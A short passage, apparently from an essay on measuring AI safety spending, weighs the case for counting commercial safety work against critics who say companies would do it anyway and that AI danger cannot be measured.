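The main argument for broad counts is that commercial work also reduces risk, often on a scale that donors can't match. Fixing a dangerous fault makes a product safer even if the company did it to keep its customers.

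Critics of broad counts answer that companies would have done most of this work anyway, and that some of the money funds more dangerous products. A bigger AI industry will spend more on compliance, moderation and monitoring even if each new model is riskier than the last. Nobody can measure the danger from AI the way scientists measure emissions, so a broad count could rise every year while the danger rose faster.
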